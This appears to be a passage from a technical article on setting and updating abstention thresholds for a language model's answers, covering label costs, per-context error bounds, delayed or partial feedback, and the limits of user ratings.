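After the updates, they certified new thresholds with 160 labeled questions for each kind of input. On one dataset, Qwen3-4B could then answer 67.0% of questions and got 3.5% of those wrong. On another, it answered only 7.3% and got 27% of those wrong. Each new kind of input required 560 labeled examples, including those for training and testing, which is 70 times as many as the eight demonstrations a user might supply.

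### Feedback from users who supply demonstrations

When all users share one threshold, one group's errors affect everyone. Suppose 5% of prompts contain demonstrations that make the model so confident in wrong answers that the system always answers. The update then keeps the overall joint error near 10% by making the system abstain more often for other users, while users with these demonstrations get only wrong answers.

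An operator can instead keep a separate level for each kind of context, so that the bound holds for each. With a step of 0.01, a kind of context with 1,000 checked prompts would have an error rate of at most 11.1%. But for someone who asks only 20 questions, a separate level would guarantee only that the error rate is at most 65%, and someone who writes new demonstrations for every question would never accumulate enough feedback on any one set.

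Feedback may also be late or missing. Gibbs and Candès assume that the right answer arrives after every question and leave delayed feedback as an open problem. If a service answers 5,000 questions a day and gets feedback the next morning, a harmful change could affect a whole day's answers before the first correction. If the operator checks only some answers, the bound applies directly only to those. An operator who checks a random 5% of answers would need about 20,000 answers to collect 1,000 outcomes. Voluntary user ratings don't require the operator to check answers, but they may miss errors that users don't notice.

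Like labels in a user's own examples, ratings reflect the user's definition of a right answer, so the support team can apply its rule for "urgent" messages without explaining it to the operator. But a user who believes that Sydney is Australia's capital will approve "Sydney", and the update will count that answer as a success.
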